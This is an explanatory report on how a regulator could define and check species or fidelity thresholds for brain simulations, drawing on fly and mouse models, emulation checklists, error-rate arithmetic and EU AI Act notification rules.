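# Verifying when a brain simulation has reached a species or fidelity threshold

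## What brain simulations are and why a rule might set limits on them

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the activity of nerve cells and the signals that pass between them. Neuroscientists have written such programs for decades, mostly for small pieces of tissue, to test ideas about how circuits work. Since 2024 they have also had a program that covers the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, and some of the people building these models expect the mouse, and eventually the human brain, to follow. Proposals to regulate this work start from the worry that a close enough copy of an animal's brain might suffer as the animal does.

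### From cells to a running model

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when enough arrive together, sends its own, usually a brief electrical pulse called a "spike". Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to another. Some make the receiving neuron more likely to spike and others less likely. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell through the stack of images, and people correct the software's mistakes in a slow stage called proofreading.

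The finished map shows who connects to whom. It does not fix how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires, so anyone who builds a connectome-based model (a simulation that takes its wiring from a measured connectome) has to measure those quantities, infer them or fit them to recordings. Most large models also simplify the neuron itself. A "point" neuron ignores the cell's branching shape and reduces its state to a single voltage $V$, which in the commonest version obeys

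$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I(t)$$

Here $I(t)$ is the summed input from other neurons, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When $V$ reaches a fixed firing level, the program records a spike, passes it on to the connected neurons and resets $V$. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments and calculate the flow of ions through its membrane, but such a model of one neuron can have millions of adjustable numbers.

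Some researchers go on to embodiment, connecting the brain model to a simulated or robotic body so that its outputs change its inputs. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, drives a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movement alters what the model senses next. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), BAAIWorm reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl but no other way of moving.

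### Simulation and emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) borrowed the distinction between simulation and emulation from computer science. A simulation need only reproduce a system's outputs, whereas an emulation must also reproduce, at a stated level of detail, the internal causal dynamics that produce them. Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction in 2025.

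The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system with input $I$ has a state $x(t)$ that changes by the rule $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ and produces an output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model with its own state $X(t)$ and rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the system's. It emulates the system if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two models can therefore agree on every tested output and still differ in $F$.

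Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until they behave differently. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A good emulation of a mouse would then do what that mouse might have done, without matching it spike for spike.

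Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions closely, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify its writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a program that had learned from video to move like a mouse might wince convincingly without containing anything that corresponds to a mouse's pain pathways.

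Even people who carefully distinguish brain simulations from other systems use the term loosely. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, told the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, that language models are in a sense brain simulators, but he denies this in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. A rule that relied on the phrase "brain simulation" alone would be similarly unclear.

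Much of the definition depends on the words "at a stated level of detail". Someone who emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the way its processor changes them, but leaves out the electronics. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be left out in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones, signalling peptides and direct electrical junctions between neurons among the things that might matter, and they treat this as a question for experiments. They propose a "minimal brain emulation", with a scoring table, but they treat accuracy separately because a model can be built in the right way and still match the animal badly.

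### How far the work has got, animal by animal

Discussions of progress usually take the animals in one order: worm, larval zebrafish, fruit fly, mouse, monkey, human.

The worm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons. Its first connectome appeared in 1986, and researchers have since made about ten more from individual animals. Modelling has lagged well behind. BAAIWorm includes 136 of the 300 neurons, and the best recordings of living worms capture about half of them. Schons attributes this gap in the recordings to movement, because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and tracking software loses the cells.

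Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record activity across most of the brain in a living fish. Zanichelli and colleagues put the larva at about 100,000 neurons and the adult at 10 million, so the word "zebrafish" alone leaves the neuron count uncertain by a factor of 100. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, offers researchers a draft connectome of a six-day-old larva with about 140,000 neurons, together with recordings of activity from the same fish. Proofreaders are still correcting the connectome. A separate dataset from Harvard and Google covers a seven-day-old larva and contains 187,053 cell bodies, including those in the spinal cord and ganglia. Most models of the fish cover single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady.

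The fruit fly is the most complete case. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton, published a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 proofread neurons. That is almost the same number as in Janelia's fish, so the species are not strictly ordered by size. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* puts the total at about 160,000 neurons. A map of the male's brain and cord followed in September. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections in it and call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

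The best-known fly model came from a group at Berkeley in 2024. They connected about 140,000 simple model neurons according to the connectome, fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming. Schons writes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, court or learn. The question of a threshold has already come up in practice for the fly, with the announcement of an "upload" in March 2026.

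A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. The largest dense map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have only begun to check them. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a US programme that aims to map the whole mouse brain. One of its grants, NIH's *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics*, is for ten cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of the total. Funding has been unsteady, and in 2025 The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported on cancelled grants for mouse connectome work. As of September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still wrote of mapping "a portion" of the mouse brain. Models also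 cover only regions, and the Allen Institute's example is a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

A regulator would want to know how soon a mouse brain could be mapped, although a map alone would not be a working model. Estimates differ. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that put the time at up to 17 years and the cost of proofreading alone at $7–21 billion. He now thinks a full map could be made in about five years for $100 million, using a technique that swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that colour each neuron differently, and better tracing software. He is an advocate of the project, and nobody has yet used the cheaper method on a whole mouse brain.

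There is much less to report for monkeys. A rhesus macaque has roughly six billion neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention macaques only in a list of species they could not cover. The human brain has 86 billion neurons. Its largest map at synaptic resolution also covers about a cubic millimetre, in which people have fully proofread 104 neurons. Yet researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, simulating about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons explains that the model was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

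In all these animals, wiring data is easier to obtain than activity data. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Wiring can be mapped in dead tissue, which can stay under a microscope for as long as the work takes, but activity must be recorded in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of mammalian brains to stay partial for the foreseeable future. A regulator should therefore expect models with excellent wiring data and a good deal of guesswork elsewhere. The Allen Institute, one of whose investigators co-wrote the 2025 survey, reports that scientists estimate it will take three to eight years to fully emulate the zebrafish and fly brains, and a few decades to emulate the human brain.

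### What a threshold rule would do, and for whom

A threshold, or tripwire, is a stated condition that triggers duties once a simulation meets it. The developer might have to notify an authority, submit the project for review, or stop. A species threshold depends on which animal's brain is modelled, for example "mouse". A fidelity threshold depends on the measured match between model and animal in structure, activity or behaviour, whatever the species.

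The reason for such a rule is that a brain simulation might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Mice can feel pain. If they feel it because of how their neurons affect one another, and not because of what the neurons are made of, then a program that reproduces those effects in enough detail may feel it too. Some philosophers hold that experience depends on living tissue or a living body, in which case no program has experiences. Others accept that a sufficiently detailed program may feel pain but doubt that point neurons come anywhere near enough detail.

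Supporters of the rule do not need to prove that a brain simulation can suffer, only that the chance is worth guarding against. Their case is stronger because software can be copied and rerun. The Allen Institute lists "countless virtual experiments" among the benefits of a digital brain, but if the model can suffer, a laboratory could copy it and run the same painful experiment on it any number of times.

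A rule motivated by concern about suffering might use species and fidelity as stand-ins for sentience, partly because people can check them. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a basic hypothesis of brain emulation is that it does not require understanding the brain. A team with a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which they change from moment to moment could, in principle, build a working brain without learning how the parts produce consciousness. The builders might then be unable to say whether their model was sentient, though they could say which animal it copied and how well. Sandberg has argued for giving emulated animals the benefit of the doubt.

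The strongest reason for caution about the rule is that the research might do a lot of good, including for animals. A reliable model could replace some experiments on live mice, and the Allen Institute expects it to speed up the search for drugs. Halting research at the wrong point would harm animals and patients. The danger is also not close on present evidence, since by Schons's account no existing model has all the components he thinks an emulation needs. But three to eight years is a short time for an authority to write a rule, find people who can apply it and settle what they should measure.

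Several bodies could apply a threshold, but each covers different work. Research ethics boards review studies at universities and hospitals, mainly to protect human participants. Animal welfare committees already weigh harm to laboratory animals against expected benefit, so the reasoning would be familiar to them, but they review only proposals to use live animals. A funder can set conditions only for projects it pays for. A regulator with legal powers could also cover private companies, which may matter sooner than expected. The fly connectomes are free to download, and Schons estimates that consumer gaming hardware can run a fly-sized model, so a small firm or a hobbyist could work on one without a grant, an animal or an institution.

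### Missed crossings and false alarms

A verifier can miss a simulation that has met the threshold (a missed crossing) or flag one that has not (a false alarm).

A crude test can easily produce both false alarms and missed crossings. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They meant this as a definition for researchers. If a regulator adopted it as the sole test of a species threshold, the Fudan model would qualify as a human brain despite its guessed wiring and missing synapses, which would be a false alarm. A mouse model with 85% of the neurons, accurate connections and lifelike activity in the circuits for pain would not qualify. That would be a missed crossing if the threshold was meant to catch faithful copies of mice.

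False alarms and missed crossings harm different parties. After a false alarm, a research team loses time and money, and patients may wait longer for a treatment, but the team can appeal and probably will. After a missed crossing, the simulated animal is harmed, if anyone is, and it cannot appeal. This gives a board some reason to set a low bar for flagging projects. How low depends partly on how rare real crossings are. Suppose a board checks 200 projects, two of which have crossed the threshold, with a test that catches 90% of true crossings and wrongly flags 5% of the other projects. On average, it will flag about two projects correctly and ten wrongly, so fewer than one flag in six is right. A test with those error rates might be good enough for deciding which projects deserve a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for ordering a halt.

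## Defining a threshold that can be checked

Suppose a statute forbids running "a mouse emulation" without a licence. An examiner who visits a laboratory will find a program, some data files and a description of how the team made one from the other. Whether the statute applies depends on which properties of the model the examiner should measure, how high each must be, and how to combine the results into one verdict, but the statute doesn't specify any of these.

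Sandberg and Bostrom partly defined thresholds for brain simulation in 2008, when they ranked the field's possible achievements. A complete scan of the brain and an inventory of its parts rank lowest. Higher up is a "functional brain emulation", which produces a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. Above that is a "species generic brain emulation", which has the species' full range of behaviour and full capacity to learn.

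A checkable rule has to rest mainly on how the team built the model, with comparisons of behaviour and brain activity against living mice as a further test. The species-generic kind of emulation, which is probably what most people mean by a mouse emulation, would make a bad legal test. Nobody has a complete list of what mice do, so a developer could always name something its program did not do. A model with a mouse's pain circuits but no ability to build a nest would fall outside a rule based on that test.

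### The 2025 checklist

The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues contains two tables that a regulator could adapt. One covers outputs: how complex the model's behaviour is, whether it shows the traits of an individual, whether it copes with situations unlike those its builders fitted it to, and over what timescale it can learn. The other has seven columns on construction: wiring accuracy, share of the brain's neurons, cell types, plasticity (how connections change with use), the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation (slower chemical signalling, for example by dopamine, that changes how whole circuits respond) and time resolution.

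Every column has four steps. In the wiring column, the steps from lowest to highest are random connections, simple statistical rules based on a few observations, complex rules drawn from systematic studies or partial connectomes, and a complete connectome with verified synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No simulation did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every simulation. The two tables have eleven columns in total, so a regulator using the scores would have to find out which columns they cover. The project's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), describes the twelve simulations in its chart as strong on connectivity but limited in behavioural validation.

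*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also defines a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation. The project's website lists five requirements. The model must cover approximately all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. The definition does not require plasticity, neuromodulation or any behaviour.

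The survey's lead author, Schons, sets a higher bar in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The "biologically faithful" emulation he describes there also has non-neural cells, full growth and pruning of connections, neurons with many compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He chose his own definition because no official one exists. After the fly "upload", Carboncopies called for careful definitions and agreed success criteria in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

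The survey measures accuracy separately from its five minimum requirements, so a model can meet all five and still be badly wrong. For example, a model with every neuron and connection of a real brain would still meet them if all its synapses were made ten times stronger, though its neurons would probably fire without pause, as in a seizure. A regulator who tested only for the minimum would treat that model the same as a working one.

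Two of the survey's five authors have built models that the checklist would cover. Philip Shiu led the Berkeley fly model and holds equity in Eon Systems, the company behind the "upload", and Anton Arkhipov helped build a large simulation of mouse cortex. Their involvement is no reason to think the criteria are wrong. But the checklist was written for researchers, who want a high score, whereas a company facing a licence requirement would want a low one.

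### Eleven levels of detail

The survey's scale for neurons stops at compartments, but Sandberg and Bostrom's list of levels, adapted from one John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop, includes much finer detail. Levels 1 and 2 treat whole brain regions as modules. Level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons, and level 4 tracks individual spikes, usually with point neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within the cell. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. Levels 8 and 9 track the state and position of protein complexes, level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 models quantum physics.

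The survey's three upper steps for neuron detail correspond roughly to levels 3, 4 and 5. A model can therefore get the top score for neuron detail and still omit everything at level 6 and beyond. A minimal brain emulation needs only level 4.

In an informal poll at the workshop on how much detail an emulation needs, most participants favoured something between levels 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought level 4 might capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that a full account probably needed level 6 or deeper. These were the views of a small group of invited experts nearly twenty years ago, and no experiment has settled the question since.

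Their disagreement depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that brains, like computers, have a level below which a modeller can ignore the details. If brains have such a level, a model at that level would behave as the brain does. Otherwise, a model at any level would omit some of the causes at work in the brain and, on Sandberg and Bostrom's account, could not be an emulation.

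The levels are useful to regulators because an examiner can determine a model's level from its equations. A rule can set its threshold at one of these levels without implying that experience begins there. The choice of level still matters, because a threshold at level 6 would exempt the whole-brain fly model and one at level 4 would include it.

### What to ask the developer for

| Property | Evidence | What it misses | How a developer could evade it |
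|---|---|---|---|
| Source animal | Species, strain, sex and age for every dataset | Whether the finished model resembles that animal | Blend in data from another species |
| Share of neurons | A count from the running code and a cited count for the animal | Whether the neurons have the right connections | Omit neurons that matter little, or split the model between two programs |
| Wiring accuracy | The version of the connectome, its error rate on a checked sample, any cut-off for weak connections | How strongly each synapse acts | Add random connections until accuracy falls below the line |
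| Neuron detail | The equations and the number of compartments per cell | Whether the numbers in the equations are right | Train simple neurons to reproduce the spikes of detailed ones |
| Cell types | A list of types and the parameters that differ between them | Types that nobody has identified | Merge similar types |
| Plasticity | The learning rule and a run in which connections change | Capacities that need no learning, perhaps including pain | Freeze the connections |
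| Neuromodulation | The modulators, the cells that release them and the cells that respond | Modulators that nobody has mapped | Build one state, such as hunger, into the fixed parameters |
| Time resolution | The time step, and a second run with a smaller one | Whether the activity is correct | Choose a step just above the limit |
| Outputs | Results on tests that the examiner chooses | What causes the outputs | Disconnect the body before the inspection |

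Most of the tricks in the last column share a weakness, because the developer has to keep the original of whatever it removes or spoils for the inspection so that it can put it back. An examiner should therefore ask for the data the team holds as well as the model it is running. A team with a full connectome on its servers can quickly restore a stripped model, but adding neurons cannot make up for a missing connectome.

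A recent review of human brain models supports this emphasis on data. The review, led by Ruohan Zhang and described in University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, covers "digital twins", models that researchers keep matched to one person's brain. It proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", on which the fidelity a team can achieve depends on the resolution, completeness and updating of its measurements rather than on the number of neurons simulated.

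The wiring threshold needs the most careful wording, because "accuracy" depends on which connections one counts. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, the developers of one synapse-detection method put the accuracy of fly connections at about 95% after discarding those with fewer than five synapses. A rule that set a percentage without a cut-off would let each developer choose one.

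A finished map also leaves out some synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 54.5 million synapses between the 139,255 neurons of FlyWire's fly, out of around 130 million in the whole brain. So about 58% of the synapses do not link two of the listed neurons, presumably because at least one side ends on a fragment that has not been joined to a cell. A rule should specify which synapses its accuracy figure covers.

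### The 90% line applied to a fly

The survey's threshold for a "whole brain" model is 90% of neurons, which for the fly means 125,330 of 139,255. Published accounts of the Berkeley model and its connectome give three different numbers. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) gives "more than 125,000 neurons" for the connectome in its abstract and 127,400 modelled neurons in its results. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives approximately 140,000 for the same model.

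A model with 125,000 neurons would have 89.8% of the brain's neurons and miss the 90% threshold by 330. A model with 127,400 would have 91.5% and pass, while one with 140,000 would have more neurons than the brain it copies. Only the 127,400 figure describes what the program ran, so an examiner should take the count from the code. On the survey's website, however, the threshold is 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and the model falls about 4,900 neurons short of that.

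The shortfall very probably arose because Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release of the FlyWire map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes two releases. The earlier has 127,978 neurons, with the optic lobes (the visual areas) only about 80% complete, and the later has all 139,255. The model's 127,400 neurons make up 99.5% of the earlier release. When proofreaders finished the optic lobes, the same model's share of the brain dropped by eight percentage points.

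Most of the neurons missing from the earlier release were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye. Between the two releases, the number of neurons rose by 8.8% but connections rose by only 3.4%. A developer trying to stay below a 90% threshold could similarly delete a tenth of the neurons, choosing ones with few connections, and lose little of the circuitry. Setting a minimum for each region would make that harder.

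Another question is whether a "whole brain" rule should count the fly's nerve cord. If the cord adds 15,000 neurons, a complete brain without it has 90.3% of the total and just passes. But the joined map of a female's brain and cord that appeared in June 2026 has about 160,000 neurons, which implies that the cord adds nearly 21,000 and lowers the brain's share to 87%. Against the male map's 166,000 neurons the share would be 84%, though that compares a female brain with a male total. Dorkenwald and colleagues also include in the brain neurons that enter it through the neck, so adding a brain count to a cord count risks counting those cells twice.

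The number of neurons in a mouse brain is an estimate, about 70 million. A 10% error in that estimate would be as large as the margin allowed by a threshold of 90% of neurons. A rule could avoid most disputes over this number by specifying a reference count and its version, whether the count includes the spinal cord, and when a new count takes effect.

### Two models against the checklist

Shiu and colleagues built the fly model from point neurons and took most of its numbers from existing data. The connectome supplied the wiring and the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the connectome images, which determined whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The electrical properties of the cells came from earlier fly recordings and models. The only free parameter was the size of the voltage change that a single synapse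 causes. The team also assumed that no neuron fires without input, and left out neuromodulation.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis (its feeding tube), and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger this movement. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. Five of the types are also necessary for the movement in real flies, and for three of these, silencing the type in the model clearly reduced MN9's firing.

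A larger test covered 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model and then, using light, in living flies. Of the 11 types that drove MN9 in the model, 10 made real flies extend the proboscis, as did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability, because only 14 types had any effect in the flies, and guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 87% of the types tested. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with one false positive.

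To check that the results depended on the wiring, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar signals activated MN9 in every run with the true connectome, but in only one run out of 100 with shuffled strengths. A regulator could ask any developer who claims or denies that a model follows a connectome to run the same test.

Some of the model's failures come from what it leaves out. In flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom suppresses another inhibitory neuron. In the model, every neuron is silent at rest, so there is nothing to suppress. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which the researchers suspected of acting through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins. Disabling a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells had the same effect as silencing the cells. This is some evidence that a minimum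 should require neuromodulation.

The simulation of mouse cortex has the opposite strengths. Its neurons are far more detailed than the fly model's, but it includes only 13 or 14% of the mouse's neurons, depending on the count used, even though it covers the whole cortex. A team from Japan and the Allen Institute ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and presented it in November 2025. The paper's title, as listed by the University of Electro-Communications (2025), gives 9 million "biophysical" neurons and 26 billion synapses. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports almost ten million neurons in 86 regions.

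The wiring is less exact. According to ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier*, the team used a database of cell types and an atlas of connectivity from the Allen Institute. The atlas shows which regions send fibres to which others, but not which neuron contacts which. Schons points out that all rodent models have to make assumptions about these contacts because detailed maps cover so little of the brain. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

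The table below scores both models on the survey's construction columns. The scores are based on the survey's wording but are not ratings from the survey itself. Both models get 0 for plasticity and neuromodulation. The Fugaku model gets 0 because features earn no points until the developer documents them.

| Column (0–3) | Fly brain | Mouse cortex | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring accuracy | 3 | 2 | 3 |
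| Share of neurons | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell types | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plasticity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron detail | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time resolution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 21 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The fly model's score for cell types is open to dispute. FlyWire's annotators have sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types, but in the model a neuron's type affects only its connections and whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. If labels count, the score rises to 2 or 3 and the model becomes a minimal brain emulation, but if only differences in how the neurons behave count, the score stays at 1. Anyone setting a threshold should specify which of the two counts.

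### All conditions, any condition, or points

A model scores $s_i$ on condition $i$, which has a minimum score of $m_i$. Under an "all conditions" rule, the model crosses the threshold if $s_i \ge m_i$ for every $i$. Under an "any condition" rule, it crosses if $s_i \ge m_i$ for at least one $i$. Under a points rule, it crosses if $\sum_i w_i s_i \ge T$, where the regulator sets the weights $w_i$ and the total $T$. The verdicts below use the survey's five requirements as the conditions and equal weights for the points rule.

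| Rule | Fly brain | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|
| All five, with the 90% line | Not crossed, because of cell types (crossed if labels count) | Not crossed, because of wiring and share of neurons |
| All five, with the 95% line | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Any of the five | Crossed | Crossed |
| 10 points | Crossed | Crossed |
| 11 points | Not crossed (crossed if labels count) | Not crossed |

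The "all conditions" rule is easy to explain to a court, but a developer can evade it by falling short on just one condition, and will choose whichever is easiest. The rule also compounds an examiner's mistakes. If the examiner judges each of five conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a model that meets all five will pass every check only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), so the examiner will miss 23% of crossings.

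With an "any condition" rule, the same arithmetic produces false alarms. If the rule used the survey's list, a simulation of just a hundred spiking neurons would cross the threshold, because it meets the requirement for point neurons. The rule makes sense only when each condition is demanding enough to justify a review by itself. For example, a regulator might choose 90% of a mammal's neurons, a verified connectome of a whole mammalian brain region, or a million mammalian neurons at level 5. The Fugaku model would easily meet the last condition.

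Such a list should include a condition based on absolute size, because percentages can mislead. The Fugaku model covers 13% of a mouse brain and the Berkeley model 91.5% of a fly brain, but the Fugaku model has about 65 times as many neurons as an entire fly brain. If the concern is suffering, the smaller but more complete model may not warrant more scrutiny. That depends on whether a mammal's cortex can suffer without the rest of the brain, which can't be determined by counting neurons.

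A points rule can hide the differences between models, as with the two tied at 10, where one has accurate wiring and crude neurons and the other has detailed neurons and approximate wiring. It can also favor the wrong model. A circuit of a thousand neurons with perfect wiring, compartments, full plasticity and every modulator would score 18 out of 21, well ahead of both, because it would lose points only for its size. Weights would help, but nobody has the evidence to set them. It would be better to set firm minimums for wiring and size and use points only to rank the models that meet both.

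Because the two errors cause different harms, a regulator could sensibly use two rules. A project that met any condition on a short list would get a closer look, while only a project that met every condition on a second list would need a licence or have to stop. The second list would state the share of neurons required and define "cell type" precisely.

### Whose brain is it?

A rule that names a species also has to cover models that don't copy any single animal. The original connectome of *C. elegans*, from 1986, is a composite of several worms. The fly's brain map comes from one seven-day-old female, a cross between two laboratory strains, but the published nerve cord maps that a team might join to it include one from a male, and that combination would be a nervous system no fly ever had. The Fugaku model combines data from many mice, none of which supplied a complete cortex.

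Combining data from several animals should not matter much for a species threshold. When the FlyWire researchers compared their map with an earlier partial map of another fly, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that a diagram of one brain should be useful for studying any wild-type fly, but they note that male and female brains differ and that the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies a good deal between individuals. A composite can therefore be typical of the species yet combine features that no single fly could have, particularly in what it could have learned. It would fail Sandberg and Bostrom's test for an individual emulation, which must resemble its original more than it resembles any other brain, but a species threshold does not need this resemblance. The threshold can accept any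 combination of animals as long as each substantial dataset comes from the named species.

Mixing species is harder to deal with, because it could let developers get around any rule that covers only mice. Suppose a model takes 80% of its neurons and wiring from a mouse and the rest from a rat. With a 90% threshold, it would count as neither a whole mouse brain nor a whole rat brain. A regulator could assign the model to whichever species supplied most of it, but a developer could then use the less protected species for the larger share. Counting the model as every species that contributed anything would prevent this, but a fly model that used one measurement from a rat neuron would then also count as a rat brain.

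A workable compromise is to count the neurons and wiring from all sources when measuring completeness, ignore borrowed values for single parameters, and apply the rule for the most protected species that supplied a substantial part, such as a whole brain region. If the parties still disagree, the examiner can adapt Sandberg and Bostrom's test for individuals and check whether the model resembles mice more than it resembles rats. This test works only if mice differ from rats, on the examiner's measures, by more than mice differ from one another. If they don't, a single rule for rodents would be simpler.

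## Who must notify the regulator, when, and with what evidence

An examiner can measure only the models that the regulator knows about. At present a team can build and run a brain model without telling any authority, and a running program leaves few traces outside the laboratory. Regulators of other technologies have addressed this problem by monitoring a resource that the activity uses in bulk, or by requiring the people responsible to report what they do. Once a brain map exists, simulation uses too little of any resource for monitoring to work well, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on a duty to notify.

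### Why computing power cannot serve as the alarm

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer then has to notify the European Commission.

A mouse brain needs far less arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of one, running at natural speed, would take around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which is $10^{14}$ operations per second. The time it would need to use up the Act's allowance is

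$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3{,}170\ \text{years}$$

A laboratory mouse lives for about two years, so the model could run through some 1,600 lifetimes first. This estimate is rough because Zanichelli and colleagues put each mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million operations per second, which gives 1,100 to 15,000 simulated years for 70 million neurons. Even a human-sized model would run through about two and a half simulated years, if each of its neurons needed as much computation as a mouse's.

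The comparison still overstates how likely a brain simulation is to set off the alarm, because the Act counts only the operations used in training, not those used to run a finished model. The closest equivalent to training is fitting a brain model to data, and the computation this takes varies so much that Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate it. For the Berkeley fly model it was probably tiny, since the team had only one free parameter to set. The Act's rule also covers only general-purpose models. The definition printed with an annotated copy of *Article 51* excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a university could run a mouse model for decades without coming under the rule.

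A much lower limit on computing speed would cover almost everyone. One top-end graphics processor can already do $10^{14}$ operations per second. The mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and each processor has 288 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need four to seven of them, or more if the links between them proved too slow. Many firms own that many for other purposes, and an insect-sized model fits on one. A developer could also stay under a speed limit by running the model slowly, as the Fudan team had to do with its human-scale model. Software will probably reduce the computing needed further. Zanichelli and colleagues expect "event-driven" programs, which update a neuron or synapse only when a spike arrives, to cut the arithmetic by about a factor of a hundred.

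One reason the AI Act uses computing power as a trigger for notification also applies to brain emulation. According to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can give early notice because training takes a lot of planning and they allocate the computing power in advance. In brain emulation, mapping the brain is the part that needs planning, since images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. A regulator could therefore learn of a mapping project years ahead from its microscopes, storage and grants. Once the team publishes the map, though, anyone can build on it, and those signs would no longer show the regulator who is doing so.

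### Two notification schemes that already exist

The AI Act's notification procedure is a useful pattern, though the condition that triggers it is not. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that shows this. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the argument is not well enough supported, the Commission rejects it and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported, and a panel of scientists can alert it to one. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

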